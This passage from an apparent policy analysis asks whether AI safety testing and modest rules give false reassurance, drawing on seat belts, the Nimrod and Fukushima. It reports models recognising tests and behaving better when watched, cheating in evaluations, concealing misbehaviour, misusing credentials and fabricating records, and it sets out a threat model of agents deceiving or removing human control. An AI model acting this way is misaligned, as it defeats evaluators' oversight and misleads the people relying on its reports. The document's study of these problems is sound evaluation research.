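Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which states that no general method can decide for every program whether it will behave in a given way. But developers could restrict themselves to systems designed to be checkable, so they would not need a method that works for every program. Today's frontier models are not designed this way. According to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, whereas mature safety-critical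 industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. Useful limits are therefore possible in principle, but nobody has yet established them for the models that companies are releasing.

### What a thousand clean tests show

Without a limit set by the design, testers have to rely on counting failures. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each use, and testers run *n* independent tests that resemble real use. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If there are none, the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would make a result with no failures less likely than that.

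When *p* is small, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be much lower than the bound, and could be zero. But a regulator who has seen only 1,000 tests, all without a failure, cannot rule out 3,000 failures in a million uses. That rate might be tolerable for spelling mistakes, but not for instructions that helped someone build a biological weapon, where one failure could be too many.

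METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, faces a similar difficulty. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it does not publish a horizon for 99% success because this would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

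The bound also depends on conditions that are hard to meet. The test results must be independent, so testers learn little more from a thousand rewordings of ten questions than from ten tests. Someone must notice each failure. The tests must also resemble actual use, which is a poor assumption for deliberate misuse because criminals do not pick requests at random. Once a criminal finds a wording that works, they can keep using it, so the average failure rate across ordinary users hardly matters.

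### The evaluation gap

There is good evidence that models perform differently in tests and in use, even when they are not responding to being tested. The "evaluation gap" that Bengio and colleagues describe has three main causes. First, many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. In a multiple-choice exam, for example, a model may find the right answer by a shortcut. Second, a good score doesn't reliably predict behaviour in use. In one experiment, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores stayed much the same. Third, people use general-purpose models for so many things that no test plan can anticipate every way of failing.

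Red-teaming, in which people search for a model's weaknesses, partly addresses this problem because the searchers can adapt to the model. But the results vary with the team's members, their instructions and the number of rounds they get. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not mean that the risks are low.

Tests can also make models look more capable than they are. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messy. He compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's records of its own research work. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's models could complete in that work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If he is right, some dangerous capabilities may be further off than the tests suggest, but the tests would still be a poor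 guide to when those capabilities will arrive.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, invalidates the 3/*n* bound if it changes how the model behaves. Suppose a model recognises 80% of the tests and behaves well in all of those, whatever it would do in use. Of 1,000 clean tests, only the 200 it does not recognise are evidence of how it would behave in use, so the bound rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. If the model recognises every test, a clean record is compatible with any failure rate, however many tests of the same kind are run.

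How often models recognise that they are being tested depends on the model, the test and the method of measurement. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that it rose from 20% to 80% while Anthropic was training Sonnet 4.5. The two sets of figures are not comparable because they come from different models and tests.

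Li and colleagues directly measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which kind each record was. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to near the level of American models within a few months.

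But Li and colleagues asked the models outright, which probably gives an upper limit on what they would notice unprompted. Some studies find that models notice tests much less often. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) examined the reasoning that models write before they answer. In 11 of 15 models, fewer than 5% of the records in any condition mentioned a test. This method is likely to miss cases, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

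The most worrying evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from a small experiment by a blogger, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. On one task, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the blogger added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. A tester who saw only the version with that line would have underestimated the problem almost fivefold. For the previous model, Fable 5.1, the added line only lowered the rate from 57% to 53%. The blogger did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and a single task cannot show how general the effect is.

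A study of OpenAI's models found the opposite bias. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar real sessions of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, the models wrote that they were being evaluated.

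The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that it was about warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resistance to malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they studied only six models and could only roughly match test cases to real ones.

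If test errors always ran in one direction, regulators could allow for them by adding a margin of safety. These two results suggest that they cannot, since one test made a model look much safer than it was and the other made six models look more careless. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developers intend, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. A confident assessment based on those results would have given false reassurance.

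### Cheating, and three answers for one model

Another problem with capability tests is that models cheat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive. AISI used an automated monitor to review the models' actions and reasoning, and staff checked the monitor's results against cases they had identified by hand.

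The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models attempted to cheat some of the time, with a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The institute treats its rates as minimums because the monitor may miss cases. When staff questioned the models afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating.

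AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and thinks the way a developer trains a model matters a great deal. It reviews its published capability results by hand and believes no undetected cheating has inflated them. Testing is therefore still useful, but cheating makes it slower and more dependent on people who know what to look for. AISI expects its present methods to become less effective as models improve.

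METR (2026) had less success with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up, and its estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated the attempts that involved cheating.

| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
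| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because the long-run trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The judgement is sensible, but it depends on the company's own figures and on the assumption that progress will continue as before, which is a weak basis for ruling out a surprise.

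Even without cheating, METR's suite of tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, as METR warned in May 2026. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR has since introduced much longer tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes, so the 16-hour limit applies to the older suite. But evaluators have to keep replacing their tests, and METR's own account of the update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the relevant capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure".

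### What compute thresholds miss

A compute threshold avoids the problem of evaluation awareness because it depends on the amount of computation used in training, which a model's behaviour during tests cannot change. The developer can also estimate that amount before training starts, when there is no model to test. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

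The amount of calculation is only a rough guide to danger, however. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training. Letting a model do more calculation while it answers a question, for example, produces large gains in mathematics, software and science. A model can therefore become more capable without crossing a threshold that counts only training calculation. Such a threshold will also miss the small but dangerous models discussed in the dispute over SB 1047.

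A fixed threshold also becomes outdated, as Ball warned. The cost of training leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer spending $10 million would pass SB 1047's $100 million threshold in less than two years. The law would then cover many models that are no longer exceptional. Meanwhile, models below the threshold become more capable as developers learn to get the same performance from less computation.

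Thresholds are better suited to choosing which developers should have to answer a regulator's questions. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, so a regulator can find them, require tests and reports, and leave small developers alone. Capabilities that need a lot of computation are also likely to appear first in those companies' models. A threshold used this way can be somewhat wrong and only waste an inspector's time or leave a model unexamined for a while. It does more damage if officials treat it as the boundary between dangerous and safe models, the misunderstanding Newsom feared.

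### Systems that nobody can test safely

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, takes the case against testing further. It covers long-term planning agents, AI systems that choose their actions for effects far in the future. Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell are among its five authors.

Cohen and colleagues consider an agent trained to obtain as much reward as possible. Because people can interrupt the reward, a capable agent would do better by deceiving them or removing their control if it had the opportunity. Until then, it has an incentive to behave well. Testing the agent with a real opportunity would be dangerous because it might take it, while a fake one is safe but teaches the tester nothing if the agent sees through it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that testing is unlikely to uncover these tendencies in a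 sufficiently capable agent. They therefore propose a ban on building such agents and strict controls on the resources needed to build them.

The weakest step in Cohen and colleagues' argument is the assumption that the agent can tell a fake opportunity from a real one. The best model in the study by Li and colleagues scored 0.89, well short of perfect, and an agent gives itself away if it falls for one convincing fake. If it turned down every opportunity that might be a test, it would also turn down some real ones, which would offer some protection. But the trend supports Cohen and colleagues. According to Infobae, OpenAI has found that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next.

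Current test results cannot settle this question. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case. This is some evidence that those models were not inclined to sabotage. But the much more capable agents that Cohen and colleagues have in mind would probably pass such a test whether they were safe or were waiting for a better chance.

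Their proposal also requires a way to recognise a "sufficiently capable" agent before anyone has built it. Regulators cannot test a system that does not exist yet, so they would have to judge it by the resources involved. That means using a compute threshold, which would miss some models. A missed model would matter more under a ban than under a duty to report, because the ban leaves no later test to catch the mistake. This is a reason to keep tests alongside a ban, but it does not answer the claim that some systems are too dangerous to build.

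### Danger is easier to prove than safety

The opposing case is that even a flawed test is worth running, because one genuine failure can prove that a model is unsafe, even though a thousand successes cannot prove that it is safe. If a model completes a dangerous task without cheating, that result still counts even if the model knew it was being tested. OpenAI gives large amounts of computing power to auditing agents, which are AI systems that search for faults in other models. Infobae reports that these agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records, and people can act on such findings without a 95% bound.

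Many safety frameworks rely on this asymmetry, since finding a dangerous capability triggers the company's protections. Some companies went further in 2025 and added safeguards because their tests were inconclusive, so they cannot easily be accused of relying on false reassurance.

Passing a test is still evidence that a model is safe, but weaker evidence than people may suppose. In an invented example, 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches half of the dangerous ones and never fails a safe one. Of the 95 models that pass, 5 are dangerous, so a model that passes has about a 5% chance of being dangerous, down from 10% before the test. If evaluation awareness weakens the test until it catches only one dangerous model in ten, 99 models pass, 9 of them dangerous, and the chance is still about 9%.

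Passing a safety test can make developers complacent. Suppose 10 models are dangerous, and developers take twice the risk with each model that passes. A test that 5 of the dangerous models pass then achieves nothing, because 5 models at double the risk are as bad as 10. A weaker test that 9 of them pass makes matters worse, because they are as bad as 18. Whether a certificate is useful or harmful therefore depends on how much its readers relax, and they cannot judge how much relaxation it justifies unless they know how many dangerous models the test catches.

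Passing a test could even become a bad sign. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour partly reassured METR, because both were easy to see and OpenAI had reported problems from its own monitoring. This suggested that the company would also notice something worse. If later models showed far fewer such faults, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It thinks evaluators cannot rule this out with ordinary tests before release and would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Anthropic acknowledges a similar doubt about its own work in its 2026 risk report. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently, and understand the monitoring better, than its researchers believe.

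## Have safety rules made people careless in other fields?

Most research on whether people take less care when a safeguard protects them is about cars. Road accidents kill so many people each year that even a modest change in driving should show up in the figures. The evidence on officials who trust paperwork comes mainly from inquiries after disasters, which explain one failure in detail but cannot show how often such failures happen.

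### Seat belts and careless driving

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without this equipment. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman objected that these studies assumed people would drive as before. Drivers who are less likely to die in a crash have less reason to avoid one, so they might drive faster or brake later. Economists now call this the Peltzman effect.

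Peltzman had no direct record of how carefully people drove. He used figures for 1947 to 1965 to estimate how the death rate varied with factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the share of young drivers, then projected the rate for later years without regulation. In Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls that his research assistant compared this projection with the actual rate and found no benefit. Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes his conclusion that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". The figures over time suggested that fewer people were dying inside cars and more outside them, but a comparison between states did not.

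A projection like this counts the effects of anything else that changed after 1965 as effects of regulation. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed Peltzman's equations and found them too unstable for prediction. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had combined deaths that should have been analyzed separately. After Robertson adjusted the model for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and removed some doubtful proxy measures, the results suggested that regulation had saved lives and showed no sign of riskier driving.

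Other economists found offsets of different sizes. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found an offset much smaller than the engineering benefit. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, thought the offset was important but could not measure it precisely. They expected restraint requirements combined with higher speed limits to reduce deaths only modestly.

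The best test so far is Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), which uses data on belt use and deaths from every US state between 1983 and 1997. All but one of the states introduced a seat-belt law in that period. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists do not wear seat belts, so belts can affect them only by changing how other people drive. If belts make drivers careless, more of these people should die as belt use rises.

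States with more belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars, but this may be because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, rather than because belts made drivers careless. Cohen and Einav therefore compared each state with itself over time, and used the timing of seat belt laws to isolate changes in belt use that were not caused by dangerous roads. They found that a 1% rise in belt use reduced deaths among car occupants by about 0.13%, with no significant effect on deaths among other people.

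In one version of Cohen and Einav's analysis, however, laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a seat belt were associated with about 9% more deaths outside cars. They could not explain this and doubted that belts were the cause, partly because the effect disappeared in another version. About 35,000 people a year were dying inside cars and 5,000 outside them, and in the same analysis these laws reduced occupant deaths by about 6%. Even if the increase outside cars was real, applying the laws nationwide would have prevented some 2,100 deaths a year and caused about 440, cancelling a fifth of the benefit.

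The main estimate is also too imprecise to rule out an offset, because there are far fewer deaths outside cars and their number fluctuates. At the top of the estimate's 95% range, raising belt use from 31% to 53% would have added about 550 deaths outside cars, less than a quarter of the roughly 2,400 it would have prevented inside them.

Seat belts saved fewer lives than engineers expected. Laboratory evidence suggested that a belt prevents 40% to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in accidents. At that rate, the same increase in belt use should have reduced occupant deaths by 10% to 13% if the new users had been typical drivers. Cohen and Einav's estimate implies a reduction of about 7%. Some of this gap could be risk compensation that their test missed, such as faster driving on motorways, where there are few pedestrians to hit. But cautious people are also more likely to obey a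 new belt law, and belts save fewer of them because they crash less often.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. Laws that let police stop unbelted drivers still reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. Most versions of the analysis again found no effect on people outside cars, but some found one, including several that gave more weight to populous states. The evidence doesn't rule out a small Peltzman effect, but a seat-belt law is clearly better than no law.

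### Drivers with something to gain

Other equipment has produced larger offsets. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) examined airbags and antilock brakes using records of individual drivers, because state averages mix people who have a device with people who do not. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to get the devices, yet the devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers attribute this to drivers trading the extra safety for quicker trips. Antilock brakes are well suited to this because they make a fast car easier to control.

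*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examined Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and found that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. This seems to have offset the safety benefit completely, as the number of casualties stayed roughly the same. Racing drivers have more reason than commuters to use the extra safety margin, because they may lose to a rival who does, while a commuter would save only a few minutes.

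### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling in the air and touched a very hot pipe. The design flaws dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

The Nimrod's safety case, which contractors and officials had prepared between 2001 and 2005, was supposed to identify this kind of hazard. British regulations required one for military aircraft from September 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, a team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

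Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how each organisation relied on the others. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard, and deliberately did not tell its customer how much remained. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team later classified the fire risk as "Tolerable".

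The review concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss. It also found that most people involved assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. This complacency existed before the rule did, and without the rule nobody would have been looking for the flaw, which had gone unnoticed for decades.

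But the safety case did give people a new reason to relax. The review says that BAE Systems' misleading presentation lulled the other two organisations "into a false sense of security". In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which the review says should have served as a warning. Someone worried by that accident could now take reassurance from a safety case that the manufacturer, the ministry and an independent adviser had all accepted.

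The failure was partly in how the rule was applied. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft hadn't helped write the safety case, and few knew it existed. Meanwhile, the organisation that supported the aircraft was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. But in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) pointed out that witnesses to an earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, had criticised railway safety cases in much the same way. Companies had outsourced them to consultants, and auditors had checked the paper trail without asking whether the safety case was any good. If a rule is badly applied in the same way in two industries, its design must be partly to blame, in this case because having a company argue that its product is safe encourages it to start from that conclusion.

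Haddon-Cave said safety cases had become "positively dangerous" in the armed forces, but he called them invaluable when properly used. He wanted to keep them, rename them "Risk Cases", and have the armed forces and their regulator write them with help from front-line staff. After his review, the government created an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement body, counts this among the review's most significant results.

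### Fukushima and the promise of safety

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and cut power to the reactors' cooling systems. Three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament, the National Diet, appointed a ten-member commission to investigate. *The official report of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, published in 2012, called the accident man-made.

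The commission found that the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all electricity. Yet regulators had told operators that they need not plan for a long blackout, because it was unlikely and other measures were in place, and had asked the operators to write the justification. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the commission described the relationship between TEPCO and the main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, as "regulatory capture", meaning that the agency served the company it was supposed to control. The agency also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

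The belief that the plants were safe made them harder to improve. According to the commission, regulators were so committed to the idea that nuclear plants were safe that they were reluctant to write new rules. TEPCO feared that new rules would interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. If a company has told a court that its plant is safe, an expensive upgrade looks like an admission that the plant was unsafe.

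Fukushima is better evidence of false reassurance than the Nimrod, because official assurances gave people a reason to resist further measures. But weak regulation was not the only cause. The regulator and TEPCO knew about the tsunami risk and had commercial and institutional reasons to do little about it, and a country with no nuclear regulator would be unlikely to have built higher sea walls. Japan had also largely left preparation for severe accidents to the operators' voluntary efforts, so the safeguard that mattered most at Fukushima was closer to a company pledge than to a binding rule.

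### Can extra safeguards backfire?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Sagan (2004) warned that this might make the plants less secure. If each guard misses 10% of intruders independently of the others, two guards together should miss 1% and three should miss 0.1%. Sagan gave three reasons why the real figures may be worse.

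Extra guards at a plant may introduce a common failure, one that defeats all the protections at once. For example, any new guard might be working for the attackers. Guards may also shirk because each expects the others to be watching. And managers may treat the added security as a reason to run the plant in a riskier way, which is known as overcompensation or risk compensation.

Simple arithmetic suggests that shirking would have to be severe to make extra guards harmful. If one careful guard misses 10% of intruders, three independent guards do worse only if each misses more than about 46%, since 0.46³ is about 0.1. A failure that defeats all the guards at once can do harm at a much lower rate. Suppose each guard has a 1% chance of being a traitor who can let attackers in whatever the others do.

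| Guards | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% |
| 2 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 4.0% |

*Invented numbers: an honest guard misses 10% of intruders.*

The second guard is well worth having, but the third and fourth make matters worse.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common failures made the system backfire, and shirking wasted effort and aggravated the common failures. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, replied to Sagan that redundancy had little relevance to nuclear security and that the choice should be based on a risk analysis. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, thought Sagan's problem arose in almost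 any decision about how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

For AI, failures with a shared cause look like the most serious of the three. A developer might run ten different safety tests and treat them as ten layers of protection. If the model recognises all ten as tests and changes its behaviour in each, they fail together.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems where parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee and failures spread too quickly for anyone to intervene. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if nobody is especially careless. An extra alarm or backup can increase the danger by adding parts that might interact.

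Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's argument, including US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. In these "high-reliability organisations", people trained constantly, checked one another's work, treated small errors as warnings and let junior staff stop a dangerous operation. Redundancy worked because people did not assume that a colleague had already dealt with a problem.

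The two theories are hard to test against each other. Perrow did not say how often a normal accident should happen, so a long safe period does not refute him. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, some of which may have been lucky. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan examined the history of American nuclear weapons, which had never exploded by accident, and found enough near misses to conclude that Perrow's account fitted better. But Perrow's argument is about which systems are dangerous, and a careful organisation may still make accidents much rarer in those systems.

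### Commercial aviation

Airlines are the best counterexample to the claim that heavy regulation makes people careless. Authorities regulate aircraft design, maintenance, pilot training and pilots' working hours. American rules, as quoted by Farnam Street, a website on decision-making, require designers to make any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing "extremely improbable". Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk fell about 39-fold, from one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

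Better jet engines, navigation and weather forecasts also made flying safer, so regulation does not deserve all the credit. Still, any carelessness that regulation caused must have been small compared with the gains in safety. Airlines and regulators learn from tens of millions of flights a year. Independent investigators examine crashes, and pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence. Pilots also have a strong reason to stay alert, because they are on the plane.

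Even so, an aircraft can be certified as safe when it is not. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a new flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. The US regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft. Authorities around the world grounded it within days of the second crash and required changes before it could fly again.

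### When cheaper safety buys more speed

Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and co-authors have modeled how risk compensation might work among AI developers. Each developer divides its effort between safety and performance. Better performance improves its chance of beating its rivals, but a more capable system needs more safety work to be equally safe. When research reduces the effort needed for safety, a developer can get more safety for the same effort, or shift some of that effort to performance. The risk of disaster can fall or rise, depending on how much effort it shifts.

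A simpler version with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A company can release a modest model worth 50 with a 1% risk of disaster, or a powerful model worth 60 with a 20% risk. A disaster would leave the company with nothing. A new safety method then halves both risks.

| | Expected value of modest model | Expected value of powerful model | Company's choice | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
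| Before | 50 × 0.99 = 49.5 | 60 × 0.80 = 48 | Modest | 1% |
| After | 50 × 0.995 = 49.75 | 60 × 0.90 = 54 | Powerful | 10% |

The method makes both models safer, yet the risk of disaster rises tenfold because the company switches to the powerful one.

A smaller or much larger improvement would have reduced the risk. If the method cut both risks by less than about 13%, the company would keep releasing the modest model, which would be a little safer than before. If it cut them by more than 95%, the powerful model would be safer than the modest one was originally. Any cut between those figures would increase the risk.

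Total risk rises in this example only if three conditions hold. The company held back the powerful model because of its danger. The powerful model is still more dangerous after the improvement than the modest one was before it. And the company doesn't have to pay for too much of the harm. If a disaster also cost it a penalty of 45 or more, it would stay with the modest model.

Competition complicates the first condition. Suppose a rival's powerful model reduces the value of the modest one to 45. The company would then release its own powerful model even without the new method, because 45 × 0.99 is 44.55, which is less than 48. Since the method would not change that decision, halving the risks would reduce the chance of disaster from 20% to 10%. Developers who are already going as fast as they can can't respond to a safer method by speeding up, so it is most likely to backfire with a developer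 that is still holding back.

These examples concern cheaper safety, but a legal rule can work differently. A ban on releasing any model with a risk above 1% would prevent the switch if somebody could measure the risk, but the switch would still be possible under a rule that requires certain tests and lets the company decide what to do with the results.

### Are AI developers more like commuters or racing drivers?

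People offset little of the added safety when they had little to gain from taking more risk, as with seat belts. Offsetting seems to have been complete in motor racing, where a cautious driver loses. AI developers are closer to racing drivers in this respect, because they compete for customers, investors and staff and can turn a safety improvement into an earlier release or a more capable product.

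In other respects, AI companies have even less reason for caution. Racing drivers took more risk even though their own lives were at stake, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would have no connection with the company that caused it. Liability or heavy fines could supply some of the missing incentive, but no company could pay for mass deaths.

Aviation shows that people can stay careful under dense regulation if they see many small failures and someone independent investigates them. AI developers do see many everyday faults, because users and testers find them all the time. But with catastrophes, they are in the same position as the people who looked after the Nimrod aircraft, who took 30 years of flying as proof that it was safe. Independent checking is also less developed in AI than in aviation, since most AI risk management is still voluntary.

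The break-even calculation at the start assumed a rule that directly reduced the risk by 10%. If riskier behaviour offset a quarter of that benefit, slightly more than the seat-belt data allow, the behavioural effect *b* would be about 3%. If it offset the whole benefit, as in Formula One, *b* would be about 11%. The seat-belt figure is probably too low for a test that a developer can use to justify a faster release. It is more plausible for a rule that the developer can't use that way, such as a duty to report accidents.

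## Do modest safeguards weaken the demand for stronger ones?

Even if a modest safeguard leaves developers as careful as before, it may make voters and legislators less interested in doing more. In the break-even calculation, this effect is the difference between *q*, the chance of a stronger measure without the modest one, and *r*, the chance with it. Researchers have measured something close to this difference for climate policy, pensions, plastic waste and insecticides. They tell some people about a modest measure, then check whether those people support a strict one less than others do. The results conflict. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on AI, so the evidence on AI comes from opinion polls and the order in which governments acted.

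### A carbon tax and a cheaper alternative

In 2019, three behavioural scientists published six experiments on whether a mild policy lowers support for a strict one. The strict policy in most of them was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon. The mild one was a "nudge", under which the government would require large electricity companies to put customers on a renewable energy plan unless they opted out.

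In the first experiment, 201 people recruited online imagined that they were policymakers. Half could introduce the tax or do nothing, and 70% of them chose the tax. The others could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55% of them chose the tax, with or without the nudge. Since they could have chosen both, the nudge seems to have made the tax look less necessary.

When the researchers repeated the comparison with about 400 people, support fell less, from 72% to 63%. If the nudge had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.069). Later experiments mostly found larger drops.

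| Strict policy | Support without the mild policy, or before hearing of it | Support with the mild policy, or after hearing of it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | 70% | 55% | 0.025 |
| Carbon tax, repeated | 72% | 63% | 0.069 |
| Carbon tax, described as costly | 46% | 38% | 0.114 |
| Carbon tax, described as costly, new participants | 45% | 26% | below 0.001 |
| The same tax, paired with a nudge about pensions | 44% | 44% | 0.910 |
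| Carbon tax, policies shown in turn | 61% | 43% | below 0.001 |
| Larger state pension, policies shown in turn | 59% | 41% | below 0.001 |
| Carbon tax, policy-school alumni | 76% | 59% | 0.001 |
| Larger state pension, policy-school alumni | 64% | 54% | 0.068 |

The pension nudge in the fifth row addressed an unrelated problem and did not lower support for the tax. This suggests that people weren't simply objecting to introducing two policies at once. The effect also ran in only one direction, as considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

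The alumni are the most relevant group for AI policy, because more than half had held jobs in which they influenced public policy. Support for both the carbon tax and the pension dropped significantly among alumni with policymaking experience, so expertise evidently does little to prevent such a drop.

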